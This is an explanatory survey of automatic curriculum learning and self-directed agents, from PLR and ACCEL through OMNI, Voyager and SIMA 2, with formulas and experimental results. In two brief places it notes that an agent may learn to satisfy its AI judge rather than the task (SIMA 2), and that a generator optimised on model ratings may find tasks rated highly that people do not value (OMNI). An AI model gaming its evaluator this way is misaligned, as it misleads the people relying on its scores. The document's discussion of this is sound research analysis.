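Training the adversary was difficult, and the next methods didn't use one. Prioritized Level Replay, or PLR, generates random levels, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates. The agent then replays stored levels, and those it hasn't played in a while are somewhat more likely to be chosen. One version of PLR trains the agent only on stored levels and uses new random levels only to find ones worth storing.

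PLR relies on finding useful levels by chance, and as the agent improves, fewer random levels challenge it. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore brought back mutation. Its algorithm, ACCEL, starts from simple levels, such as an empty room. It makes small edits to levels on which the agent has high regret, and keeps the edited levels if their estimated regret is still high. This works if similar levels have similar regret, which is plausible for two mazes that differ by one wall.

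ACCEL's walker courses became about as hard as POET's, using a single graphics processor and under 0.5% of the training steps, by the higher of the paper's two figures. ACCEL also trained one walker to handle every course, whereas POET had produced a group of specialists. But ACCEL's walkers seldom got through when Parker-Holder and colleagues tested them on terrain modelled on six of the hardest courses POET had solved. The test was somewhat harsh, because ACCEL's walkers faced a new layout every time, while POET's specialists had each solved one fixed layout.

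### When regret estimates go wrong

PLR and ACCEL estimate regret from the agent's own predictions of its score, because they have no antagonist to compare it with. One common estimate is high when the agent does better than it predicted. Another is the agent's best score so far on a level minus the score it now predicts.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested whether these estimates find useful levels for a simulated robot that finds its way around obstacles with a laser scanner. They used an agent trained with PLR to collect 2,500 levels, spread evenly from ones it almost never solved to ones it almost always solved. The best-score estimate did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level. It rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to favour levels the agent could already solve. The other estimate was a little better, but so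 noisy that it also ranked many solved levels near the top. Rutherford and colleagues conclude that the estimates track success rate and not regret. That claim is stronger than the slight correlation in this test supports, but either way the agent was spending much of its training on levels it had mastered. The researchers suspect that the agent sees too little of its surroundings to predict its own score well.

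Their alternative uses only the agent's success rate on a level, *p*, and defines learnability as

learnability = *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and gives the agent something to learn from, and 1 − *p* is how much room the agent has to improve. Their product is a rough measure of expected improvement.

| Success rate *p* | Calculation | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
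| 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.0475 |

Compared with a level the agent solves 95% of the time, a level it solves half the time is worth more than five times as much, and one it solves 10% of the time is worth nearly twice as much. Researchers who train language models to write problems for other models have also had to decide how to reward difficulty.

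With typical settings, the agent tries 5,000 random levels, and the program keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for a while on an equal mix of these and new random levels before the program measures learnability again. Rutherford and colleagues tested each agent on 10,000 random but solvable levels and looked at the ones where it did worst. Their method did better than the others on these levels in single-robot navigation and in two other environments. It also did better in a version with several robots, which they tested differently. In the single-robot task, the methods were about equal when averaged over all levels, so the agents trained with their method had mainly become more reliable on the difficult ones.

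These results don't discredit the theory of regret. When Rutherford and colleagues considered only levels they knew to be solvable, the best possible success rate was 1, so regret was 1 − *p*, where *p* is the agent's success rate. Choosing levels by this number worked about as well as choosing by learnability. It worked badly once they allowed unsolvable levels, because an impossible level gets the same score as a solvable level that the agent always fails.

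Learnability also has limits. It applies only to tasks that an agent either passes or fails, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in worlds without chance events. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, point out that if luck decides a level, the success rate can stay near 0.5 forever, so the level keeps getting the top score while the agent learns nothing. They suggest also measuring learning progress, the rate at which the success rate is changing, which would be zero for such a level. Learnability also gives every level with a success rate of zero the same score, whether the level is impossible or the agent is about to solve it.

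### XLand, AdA and the space of goals

Mazes and obstacle courses vary in terrain, but the task is always to reach the other end. DeepMind's XLand also varied the goals. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an XLand task as a combination of a three-dimensional world, a goal for each of up to three players, and the behaviour of the other players.

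The program assembles goals from a fixed set of relations, such as being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it, and their opposites. These can apply to players, floors and objects, which come in three colours and four shapes. The program joins relations with "and" and "or", so a goal might be either to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or to see an opponent. In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen. A player gets a point for every moment its goal is met.

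Stooke and colleagues generated training tasks in response to how the agents were doing, because a single fixed mixture of tasks did not train good agents. They kept adjusting the generator so that the whole population improved on its weak tasks as well as its strong ones. Each new generation of agents began by learning from the previous one, and earlier agents served as opponents. They show an agent playing capture the flag after training on 700,000 different games that did not include it.

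The final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve. This is a fairly easy standard, since an agent could meet it by satisfying its goal for a moment. More impressively, about half an hour of further training on a new task often improved the agent greatly, while training from scratch frequently failed.

The agent could see its goal but not its reward, so it had to recognise when it had succeeded. In some tasks it seemed to experiment until the goal was met and then stop. It was therefore judging success to some extent, but only against a goal it had been given.

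AdA, the successor, placed more emphasis on exploration. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) added "production rules" to XLand and could hide some or all of them from the player. The agent could have several trials at a task. It kept its memory when the world reset between trials, so it could use what it learned in one trial to do better in the next. The much later island agents similarly relied on memory when they kept notes.

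People had fixed the space of possible goals in both projects. That alone isn't a very serious limitation, since a few simple relations were enough to express capture the flag. The more serious restriction is that an XLand goal is always a condition on the state of the world at one moment. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how varied they are, since billions of combinations can all be goals of this one kind. "Throw the block higher than last time" compares two moments, so it can't be an XLand goal, and neither can "do something you haven't done before". The island agents tried both sorts of thing. DeepMind's designers could have added a rule for throwing higher, but the idea would have come from them.

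### Environments written as code

By 2026, language models could write training environments. OMNI-EPIC had already used such models to program a variety of interesting tasks. Mitsides and colleagues wanted sequences of levels in which each level prepares the agent for a harder one. Their system, Dreaming in Code, trains an agent for Craftax, a game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights its way down through dungeons. Advanced items require simpler ones, so an agent that skips a step gets stuck.

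The system keeps an archive of levels and looks for those that the agent solves at least half the time but whose variations, if any, are still too hard. Among these, it prefers levels with high learnability. A language model receives a description of the chosen level and the agent's recent success rates. It describes a new level, then writes it as a Python program. The program can change the landscape, the player's starting equipment, the goal and some of the rules, including how much damage enemies do. A short trial run removes programs that crash. The agent spends a fifth of its training on the real game and the rest on new and archived levels.

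One early level, for example, gave the agent equipment and ready-made workstations so that it could practise making iron armour. Once the agent was good at this, the language model wrote a version without the workstations and extra supplies.

The agent also needed a large bonus for completing each level's goal. Without the bonus, it ignored the goal and collected the small rewards that the game gives for things like eating. The language model then couldn't distinguish levels that were too hard from levels where the agent hadn't pursued the goal.

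After two billion steps of training, agents trained with Dreaming in Code scored 48.55 on average in new Craftax worlds, 17% more than the best alternative. They made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15%. They also beat two kinds of enemy that agents trained with the other methods never beat, in 15% and 11% of games respectively.

Mitsides and colleagues then removed or weakened parts of the system to see which mattered:

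| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Starting levels picked at random | 46.44 |
| Medium-sized language model | 45.88 |
| Small language model | 44.38 |
| Language model sets goals but can't change the world | 42.82 |
| Ordinary training without a curriculum | 41.59 |
| Language model sees neither a starting level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

Levels written by a language model did not help when the model had no information about the agent's performance. Setting goals without changing the world helped only a little, so most of the benefit came from making difficult things temporarily easier. Picking the starting level at random lowered the average by only two points, but success against the two difficult enemies fell below 1%.

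Ordinary training, with no curriculum, was the best alternative to Dreaming in Code. The older curriculum methods in the comparison, including PLR and Rutherford and colleagues' method, did no better. This may be partly because they could only choose between random maps, while Dreaming in Code could hand out equipment and weaken enemies. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that code is a good way to describe levels, but it didn't test how well the older selection rules would work with the same freedom.

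### Curricula from watching the agent

Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, address the blind spot at a success rate of zero. They trained teams of agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft. After each stage of training, a small model that can interpret video receives recordings of the team, its win rate and a list of earlier tasks, and recommends what to train on next.

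In one case, the team had never won. The video showed that it had gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to a single remaining enemy. Learnability would be zero, so a program that relied on it would move on. The video model recommended staying with the same battle, and the win rate rose to about 80%. One case can't establish much, since any program that kept repeating tasks would have stayed with the battle too. But Pantè and colleagues also report that the video model's curricula worked better than those from a version without the video and from methods based on numerical scores.

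The model has less freedom than the one in Dreaming in Code because it can't create new battles. If it names a battle that doesn't exist, the software replaces it with the available battle that has the most similar name.

### Robustness inside a space of levels

Training in generated environments can make an agent robust to levels that nobody prepared it for. The evidence for this is good when those levels come from the space that the designers described. The regret guarantee covers only that space, and the human-designed mazes used to test PAIRED were new arrangements of the same kind of blocks.

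In mazes far larger than any they had trained on, ACCEL's agents reached the goal 53% of the time, compared with 25% for PLR's agents. The successful ACCEL agents roughly followed the wall on their left, which works in a simple maze of any size. ACCEL's walkers had trained on stumps, gaps and rough ground, but not stairs. They solved 12% of the stair courses, compared with between 44% and 73% of the courses with a single familiar obstacle. Stairs may simply be harder, but the result is also consistent with the walkers having learned to handle certain obstacles rather than uneven ground in general.

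None of these experiments can show whether an agent would find something worth doing if it stopped receiving new levels. Judged as a whole system, including the program that makes the levels, Dreaming in Code does order its own tasks, and its choices are far better informed than POET's random changes. But people chose the overall aim of becoming good at Craftax, and the language model built its goals from items on the game's list of achievements.

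## Experiments in which the agent picks its own goals

An autotelic agent chooses what to practise, unlike the agents in the mazes and obstacle courses, which practised whatever a separate program gave them. Much of the work on autotelic agents comes from Pierre-Yves Oudeyer's group at Inria, a French research institute for computer science. The group began with robots and later adopted reinforcement learning.

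### The loop

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, survey this work and define a goal as a pair. One part is a compact description that the agent's network can take as input, and the other is a function that scores progress towards the goal. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. It observes its starting situation.
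2. It samples a goal from its space of goals.
3. It acts, with the goal as an extra input to its policy.
4. It scores the result against the goal. It can also rescore the attempt against other goals, because a robot that pushes a cube to the wrong place has still found out how to push a cube there.
5. It updates its policy and its rule for sampling goals. More advanced agents also update the space of goals and the scoring functions.

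Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic if it picks its own goals, even if designers fixed the list of goals and wrote the scoring functions, as they usually do. The label can also depend on what we count as part of the agent. At the start of each episode, a system called Agent57 picks a number that sets the balance between the task's reward and a reward for exploring. If we call that number a goal and count the picking mechanism as part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic without any change to its code. So we can't learn much from the label about how much an agent decides.

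### Why prediction error fails and learning progress works better

To choose well, the agent needs some measure of which goals are worth pursuing. An early idea was to reward curiosity, defined as prediction error, so that the agent gets more reward when it predicts the next observation badly. This works as long as the errors come from things the agent can learn. But if one room contains a machine that flips a coin, the agent's best guess will always be wrong half the time. The machine, like the noisy television, will keep producing reward, while a door that the agent has learned to open will produce none.

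Learning progress bases the reward on the change in an agent's error rather than on the error itself. An agent predicting coin flips stays at an error of one half, so it makes no progress and gets no reward. The idea dates from the 1990s, and in 2007 Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan suggested measuring progress in an agent's success at its goals instead of in its predictions.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, use a simple version. Let *C* be the agent's success rate over its last *l* test attempts at a kind of goal. Then

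LP = *C*(latest *l* attempts) − *C*(the *l* attempts before those)

and the agent chooses the kind of goal *i*, out of *N*, with probability

*P*(*i*) = ε/*N* + (1 − ε) · |LP*ᵢ*| / Σ|LP*ⱼ*|

where ε is the share of choices that it makes at random. Suppose ε is 0.3 and there are three goals:

| Goal | Earlier success | Latest success | LP | Chance of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 |
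| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Improving | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The random share matters because learning progress, like learnability, is zero for any goal the agent has never achieved. The formula uses the absolute value of LP so that the agent also returns to goals it is forgetting. If its success on the mastered goal fell to 0.9, the chance of practising it would rise from 0.1 to about 0.33.

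In practice, learning progress reduces the noise problem but doesn't remove it. If a coin toss decides whether the agent succeeds, the success rates of two runs of 50 attempts will differ by about eight percentage points on average, and the formula counts that difference as progress. Longer runs shrink the false signal but make the agent slower to notice real changes.

### A robot arm that schedules its own practice

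CURIOUS controls a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes. It has four kinds of goal: moving the gripper to a point, pushing a cube to a point on the table, lifting a cube to a point in space, and stacking one cube on the other. The agent picks the kind of goal based on learning progress and picks the exact target at random. In about a tenth of its episodes, it acts without exploring to update its estimates of its success rates.

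In the run that Colas and colleagues describe in detail, the arm learned the four skills in that order, although nobody had specified it. During the first 35,000 episodes, it made little progress on lifting and stacking and rarely practised them. At around 80,000 episodes, it began to get worse at lifting, and the formula made it practise lifting again.

Researchers compared CURIOUS with a version of the same network that chose kinds of goals at random. In one test, after both had learned to handle the cubes, the researchers shifted the position at which the agent perceived one of them. CURIOUS regained 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, while the random version took 78,000. In another test, they added impossible kinds of goal, which involved pushing moving cubes that were out of reach. With seven impossible kinds and four achievable ones, the random version spends an average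 of seven in every eleven episodes on impossible goals. The advantage of CURIOUS grew as they added more impossible kinds.

This is good evidence that an agent can schedule its own practice, although random choice is a weak baseline. However, Colas and colleagues, not the agent, defined all the kinds of goal and wrote the rules for scoring them. They describe this as scaffolding that a fully autonomous agent would have to do without.

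IMAGINE, a system from the same group, does invent goals. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. The agent acts in a small world of animals, plants and furniture, and a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent has just done. If the agent has heard "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats the two verbs as interchangeable, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree" even if it has never seen that happen. Some of the goals it invents are impossible, such as "grow red lamp".

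IMAGINE also learns from the descriptions to recognise whether a scene matches a sentence, so it can score its attempts at goals it has made up. It can therefore propose goals and judge success, two of the five abilities, both of which CURIOUS leaves to its designers. But it relies heavily on the caregiver program, which sets out the objects that each chosen goal needs and describes only outcomes that the designers considered meaningful.

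### A language-model agent that predicts its own progress

CURIOUS could keep a separate record for each kind of goal because there were so few kinds. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) gave a language-model agent 25,000 goals and 500,000 practice episodes. The average of 20 attempts per goal was too few to measure progress on each one separately.

The goals come from a text game, Little-Zoo, in which the agent grows plants with water, feeds plants to herbivores and feeds herbivores to carnivores. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects. Some combinations are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water to grow plants. Impossible goals make up 80% of the list, and only about 25 goals (0.1%) involve growing a carnivore.

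MAGELLAN trains a second copy of the agent's language model to read a goal and predict the chance that the agent will achieve it. The program keeps earlier versions of this predictor. The estimated learning progress is the difference between what the current version and an older one predict:

|*C*_now(*g*) − *C*_earlier(*g*)|

Because the model represents similar goals similarly, an attempt to grow one plant also changes its predictions for other plants. This lets MAGELLAN estimate progress on goals the agent has hardly tried.

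Over eight runs, MAGELLAN reached at least 90% success in every category. Random choice did not, and neither did a method that kept a separate record for each goal, which never mastered the carnivore category. When Gaven and colleagues tested both methods of prediction on new goals, MAGELLAN was off by 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method with separate records had none for the new goals, so it predicted failure every time and was off by 0.53.

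One method learned faster than MAGELLAN, but it used groups of goals that people had sorted in advance, with all the impossible ones together. MAGELLAN had to learn which goals were impossible, so coming second is still a good result. The experiment used a very small model, with 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending the findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

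### Interestingness

Learning progress is hard to measure, but a more basic weakness is that an agent can keep improving at things that don't matter. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that learns to arrange silverware in one slightly new pattern after another. Each pattern is learnable, so the agent has no reason to stop.

A sense of interestingness is still missing. Zhang and colleagues define this only loosely, to mean that a task is worth learning and sufficiently new. They think every simple formula for it has failed because the system finds a way to score highly without doing anything interesting. They propose asking a language model instead, because it has learned from the large amount people write about what they find interesting or boring.

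OMNI first gives each task a weight based on learning progress. It then prompts a language model with the tasks the agent already does well, and the model labels each of the others as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the weight of any task labeled boring by 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They treated 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, then added 90 boring repeats, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and a third used a simulated kitchen in which GPT-4 also made up the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned across ten runs. A task counts as learned at a 20% success rate in the first two worlds and 60% in the kitchen.

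| How the agent's tasks were chosen | Crafter, interesting | Crafter, interesting and boring | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

OMNI's agents even learned more of the boring, repetitive tasks, though they rarely practised them. The varied practice probably gave them skills that those tasks also required.

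The Crafter result is convincing, but it tests a fairly modest kind of judgement. The researchers had decided that repeated tasks were boring, and GPT-3 classified them the same way. OMNI did about as well as a version that used a hand-made oracle in place of the language model. *OMNI* (2023), a longer version of the paper, reports that the method also coped with two other kinds of redundant task: those that combined two interesting tasks, and those that repeated a task under a different name. None of the three tests required the model to judge which of two quite different activities was more worthwhile.

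The kitchen result is harder to interpret because much of OMNI's lead could come from GPT-4 suggesting easier tasks rather than more interesting ones. GPT-4 suggested tasks such as picking up the knife, while the other two methods drew on random combinations of up to ten steps, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread.

### Writing the tasks as code

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model also builds the worlds. It gets a few similar tasks from an archive, including some that earlier robots failed, and proposes a new one. It then writes a Python program that sets up the scene, rewards progress and checks for success. A second call to a language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards it if it isn't interesting enough. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task, starting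 as a copy of the robot that solved the most similar earlier task. If the robot fails, the language model can revise the program and try again.

In one run, robots learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the model proposed a bridge with both. A robot learned to cross that too. After a robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the model left pushing out of later platform tasks. Robots in this run learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the model rejected one task as uninteresting.

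Faldor and colleagues also ran OMNI-EPIC for 200 rounds without training any robots, assuming that every task had been solved. It produced a significantly wider range of tasks than versions without the archive or without the requests for interesting tasks. The experiment tested how well the language model could invent varied tasks, but not whether a robot could learn them.

In the runs with real training, OMNI-EPIC again produced the most tasks that were both solvable and interesting. But a language model judged which tasks were interesting, so the test partly measured whether the system's tasks matched the judgments of the kind of model it was built around. OMNI-EPIC's checks for success also agreed with the verdicts of 50 human participants only 72.7% of the time.

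### Whether borrowed taste can go beyond its source

A language model learns what is interesting from human text, so it may recognise what people already find interesting and miss anything nobody has thought of. It may also be recalling tasks from its training data rather than inventing them.

Faldor and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they argue that recycled tasks would still be useful for training. They also searched online for the same environments and didn't find them. And they suspect a model that keeps seeing a growing archive of discoveries could go well beyond human data.

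The first reply is right, but making it means conceding the point about invention. The second rules out exact copies but not new arrangements of familiar parts, such as the bridge with gaps and moving segments. The third is the most important, because Hughes and colleagues allowed that a fixed model might keep producing novelty if its input kept changing, and the archive does keep changing. But 200 rounds can't show whether the novelty would continue, and Faldor and colleagues present the idea that it would as a hypothesis.

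The model's ratings may also become less reliable with use. The longer *OMNI* paper predicts that if developers train a task generator to maximize these ratings, the generator will eventually find tasks that the model rates highly and people don't. The proposed remedy is to keep correcting the model with human judgements. That is sensible, but it gives people back part of the decision about what is worth doing.

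### Predicting what practice will lead to

A task can also be worth practising because of what it lets the agent learn later. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) divides the value of practising a task into three parts: improvement on the task itself, immediate effects on other tasks, and effects on what the agent can learn later. Learning progress measures only improvement on the task itself.

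Before training starts, their method asks a language model which tasks would help with which others. It uses the answers to estimate each task's downstream potential, meaning how much the tasks that follow from it matter. Leaving out some scaling, it then scores a task as

score = |learning progress| × (importance + α × downstream potential)

where α sets how much the future counts. The language model also names skills whose mastery would suggest that the agent is ready for a task it has never managed. This addresses the blind spot at zero success, and a tenth of the practice goes to tasks chosen with this signal.

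Pappalardo and colleagues wrote 256 goals for the game Craftax and first picked out four as targets, one at a time. These are the average success rates on each target over five runs:

| Target | Practising only the target | Learning progress | With the language model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 0% | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 wood | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 0% | 79% |

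On the fourth target, defeating a skeleton, learning progress eventually did about as well but took longer. Results varied a lot between runs. The comparison also put learning progress at a disadvantage because only the target counted as important, so the method had no basis for preferring any of the other 255 goals until the agent made some progress on the target.

The agent reached its target of 64 wood by practising smaller amounts, although OMNI treats collecting more and more wood as the standard example of a boring, trivial variation. Whether a variation is trivial depends on what it leads to, so a judge that looks only for novelty could reject useful stepping stones.

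When all 256 goals counted equally, the predictions helped less. They sped up early learning for an ordinary agent but made little difference by the end. For an agent that could use skills from other goals as subroutines, they raised average success from 25.5% to 31.3%. Predicting what a skill will lead to presumably helps more when the agent can reuse that skill directly.

### What the agents supplied

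| Ability | CURIOUS and MAGELLAN | IMAGINE | OMNI-EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose goals | Designers | Agent, by recombining the caregiver's words | Language model |
| Order them | Agent | Mostly chance | Language model, using the robots' record |
| Judge success | Designers | Agent, after learning from the caregiver | Language model, through code |
| Keep and reuse what was learned | Agent, in its network | Agent, in its network | Archive of tasks and trained robots |
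| Decide what is worth doing | Designers, through the formula | Designers, through the caregiver | Language model, following the designers' prompt |

The evidence is strongest for ordering goals, which CURIOUS and MAGELLAN did well without being given information about which goals were easy. OMNI-EPIC fills more of the table, but only if we count the language model and the robots as one agent, because the robots don't choose anything.

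Agents remain weakest at deciding what is worth doing. Learning-progress agents pursue improvement because a formula rewards it. The language model in OMNI has more freedom, but its prompt sets the ultimate goal, which is to "learn as many interestingly different skills as possible". People had already decided that variety was worth pursuing, and the model's job was to recognise variety.

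## Language-model agents that explore open worlds and store skills

In OMNI-EPIC, a language model invented the tasks and separate robots learned them. Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, relied on a language model for both jobs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose each task, write a program to carry it out, and judge whether it had worked. (This is a different Wang from the one who created POET.)

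Minecraft has no fixed ending. Players gather materials to make tools, and better tools let them mine better materials, in a sequence called the technology tree that runs from wood through stone and iron to diamond. Like the island agents, Voyager learned without changes to its model's parameters, by keeping records and storing programs.

### How Voyager learns a skill

Voyager has three parts:

- **The curriculum.** GPT-4 receives a prompt with the aim to "discover as many diverse things as possible", along with the agent's inventory, its surroundings, and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed. It replies with one task that should be new and interesting but not too hard. Like OMNI, Voyager therefore borrows its sense of what is interesting from a language model.
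- **The skill library.** When a program works, Voyager saves it under a short description that GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes. For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts some general advice, and Voyager looks up the five programs whose descriptions are closest in meaning to that advice and the latest messages from the game.
- **The loop.** GPT-4 writes a program, and the software runs it and returns any error messages. A second copy of GPT-4 then checks the agent's state and either confirms success or suggests a correction. After four failed attempts, the curriculum picks another task.

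Making a furnace shows how these parts fit together. The curriculum proposes crafting one, GPT-4 writes a program called craftFurnace, and the checker looks for a furnace in the inventory. If it finds one, Voyager adds the program to the library. Later, when the agent has raw iron, the curriculum proposes smelting five pieces. The new program calls craftFurnace if it doesn't find a furnace, then puts the furnace on an empty spot beside the agent and smelts the iron with coal. Voyager saves this program too, so later programs can smelt iron without spelling out how to make a furnace.

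The loop matters because GPT-4 often gets the first attempt wrong. In one case it wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe", and an error message showed that no such item existed. It then rewrote the program to make a wooden axe from acacia planks.

### How much each part contributed

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three general methods for running language-model agents, which they adapted to Minecraft. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, about 3.3 times as many as the best of the others. It also moved up the technology tree much faster. The table gives the number of rounds each agent needed, averaged over three runs. AutoGPT was the strongest of the three alternatives, and the other two never made even a wooden tool.

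| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |

The researchers then removed parts of Voyager to see which ones mattered. Replacing GPT-4's curriculum with random tasks cut the number of items Voyager obtained by 93%. The random tasks came from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained in its own runs, so an agent with no tools might have to make a diamond sword. The result shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but not that GPT-4's order was especially good. A better comparison is a ten-step route to diamond that the researchers wrote by hand. It also led to fewer items than GPT-4's curriculum, though it wasn't designed to find a variety of them.

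Removing the self-check cut the number of items by 73%. Without it, the agent had no good way to decide whether to try again or move on.

Without its library, Voyager found new items at first but levelled off later. Wang and colleagues also put agents in a new world with an empty inventory and gave them four new tasks, such as making a compass, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with its library and in 11 without it. The library mainly saved time, as Voyager needed 18 to 21 rounds per task with it and 26 to 36 without it. AutoGPT failed all 12 attempts alone but succeeded in four when it could use Voyager's library, so the programs were of some use to an agent that hadn't written them.

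### Discovery or recall

Voyager's designers gave it the aim of discovery but also limited the tasks it could propose. Their prompt listed the kinds of task to propose, such as mining, crafting, smelting and killing. It ruled out building, planting and trading, in some cases because Voyager couldn't see the screen to check the result. *VoyagerVision* (2025) notes that the curriculum prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

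GPT-4 controls the Voyager agent in Minecraft through a programming interface. One function finds and mines any named block within 32 blocks of the agent, so GPT-4 never has to steer or aim. If the agent dies, it comes back with everything it was carrying.

Voyager's most important advantage was that its language model had been trained on text about Minecraft. Wang and colleagues connected GPT-3.5 to a Minecraft wiki but called this optional, because the model already understood the game well. The item count is the same whether Voyager makes an iron pickaxe because it learned from experience that it needs one or because it recalled from training that players usually make one after a stone pickaxe.

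Voyager's mistakes suggest that much of its curriculum came from recall, or from guesses based on what the model recalled. The curriculum sometimes included making a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game at the time. Nothing the agent had seen in Minecraft would have suggested a copper sword, but it is a natural guess for a model trained on text about iron and gold ones.

Knowledge of the game wasn't enough by itself, though. AutoGPT also ran on GPT-4 and did far worse, so Voyager's design clearly helped the model use what it knew. That ability is valuable, and human players read wikis too, but it is weak evidence that Voyager could explore a world nobody had written about. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, an observer who has read the wiki would find little new in Voyager's discoveries.

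Researchers can separate discovery from recall by changing the rules so that the agent makes mistakes if it relies on memory, or by using a world the model can't have read about, as Cloos and colleagues did with their island.

### SIMA 2 and worlds made by Genie 3

Google DeepMind took the second approach with SIMA 2, an agent that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller language models, and trained it further on recordings of people playing games and on tasks with automatic checks (*SIMA 2*, 2025). They then tested whether the agent could teach itself ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never trained on. They chose ASKA partly because it was first released in June 2024, recently enough to be new to Gemini too.

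SIMA 2 improves by repeating four steps:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and sets a task that the agent can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches a video of the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. The designers adjusted its instructions until its scores matched human preferences on a small set of recordings.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts.

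DeepMind first tested this with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire, in place of the task setter. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at less than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours. But the scores came from the same Gemini judge that had guided the training, so the agent may partly have learned to do what this judge scores highly.

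The full version, in which Gemini also set the tasks, provides better evidence. People had told the task setter to focus on skills for progressing in the game, and it gave extra practice where the agent was weak, such as in the crafting menu. After this practice, a person instructed the agent step by step through the early part of the game. The agent built a shelter within an hour and got much further than it had before. Building a shelter is real progress in the game, regardless of how the Gemini judge would score it, but the person chose the order of the steps.

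DeepMind then moved the agent to worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates a scene from a text description and updates it as the agent moves. SIMA 2 trained on tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a candy shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most test tasks in natural scenes it hadn't trained on, such as walking to a red mushroom. Gemini scored the attempts, but *SIMA 2* does not specify who wrote the tasks.

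The Genie 3 result is good evidence that practice in generated worlds can carry over to quite different ones. It also reduces the problem of recall, since no one could have written a guide to a scene that didn't exist yet. But candy shops and mushrooms are familiar, and the tasks mostly involved finding them. *SIMA 2* suggests that the agent could keep inventing and learning new tasks forever. The experiments don't establish this, and in ASKA a separate model, the task setter, invented the tasks.

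### Skills in files and skills in weights

Voyager stores what it learns as programs, while SIMA 2 changes its weights, the numerical parameters of its network. Some skills are hard to store outside the weights. An agent can learn from written advice that it should chase a deer, but the advice does little to improve its aim. Before its training on games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the games SIMA 2 trained on, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7%, despite considerable work on their prompts.

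Training on games also weakened other abilities. Compared with the original Gemini model, SIMA 2 scored 8.4% lower on a coding test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. *SIMA 2* calls these reductions modest, but losing almost a fifth of the science score seems substantial. Most of the loss probably came from the initial game training, since DeepMind measured it before the agent began to teach itself ASKA.

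Storing skills in files leaves the model unchanged. According to *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026), it also suits office and programming work because the tools and conventions there change faster than developers can retrain a model. But the agent has to find the right file, understand it and be able to follow it. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), which studies agents that operate ordinary desktop software, notes that revising a written skill won't necessarily help an agent that clicks in the wrong place.

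| | Skills in files | Skills in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Explicit procedures and facts | Perception, timing and movement |
| To change a skill | Edit or delete a file | Train again |
| Can people inspect it? | Yes, by reading it | Only with difficulty |
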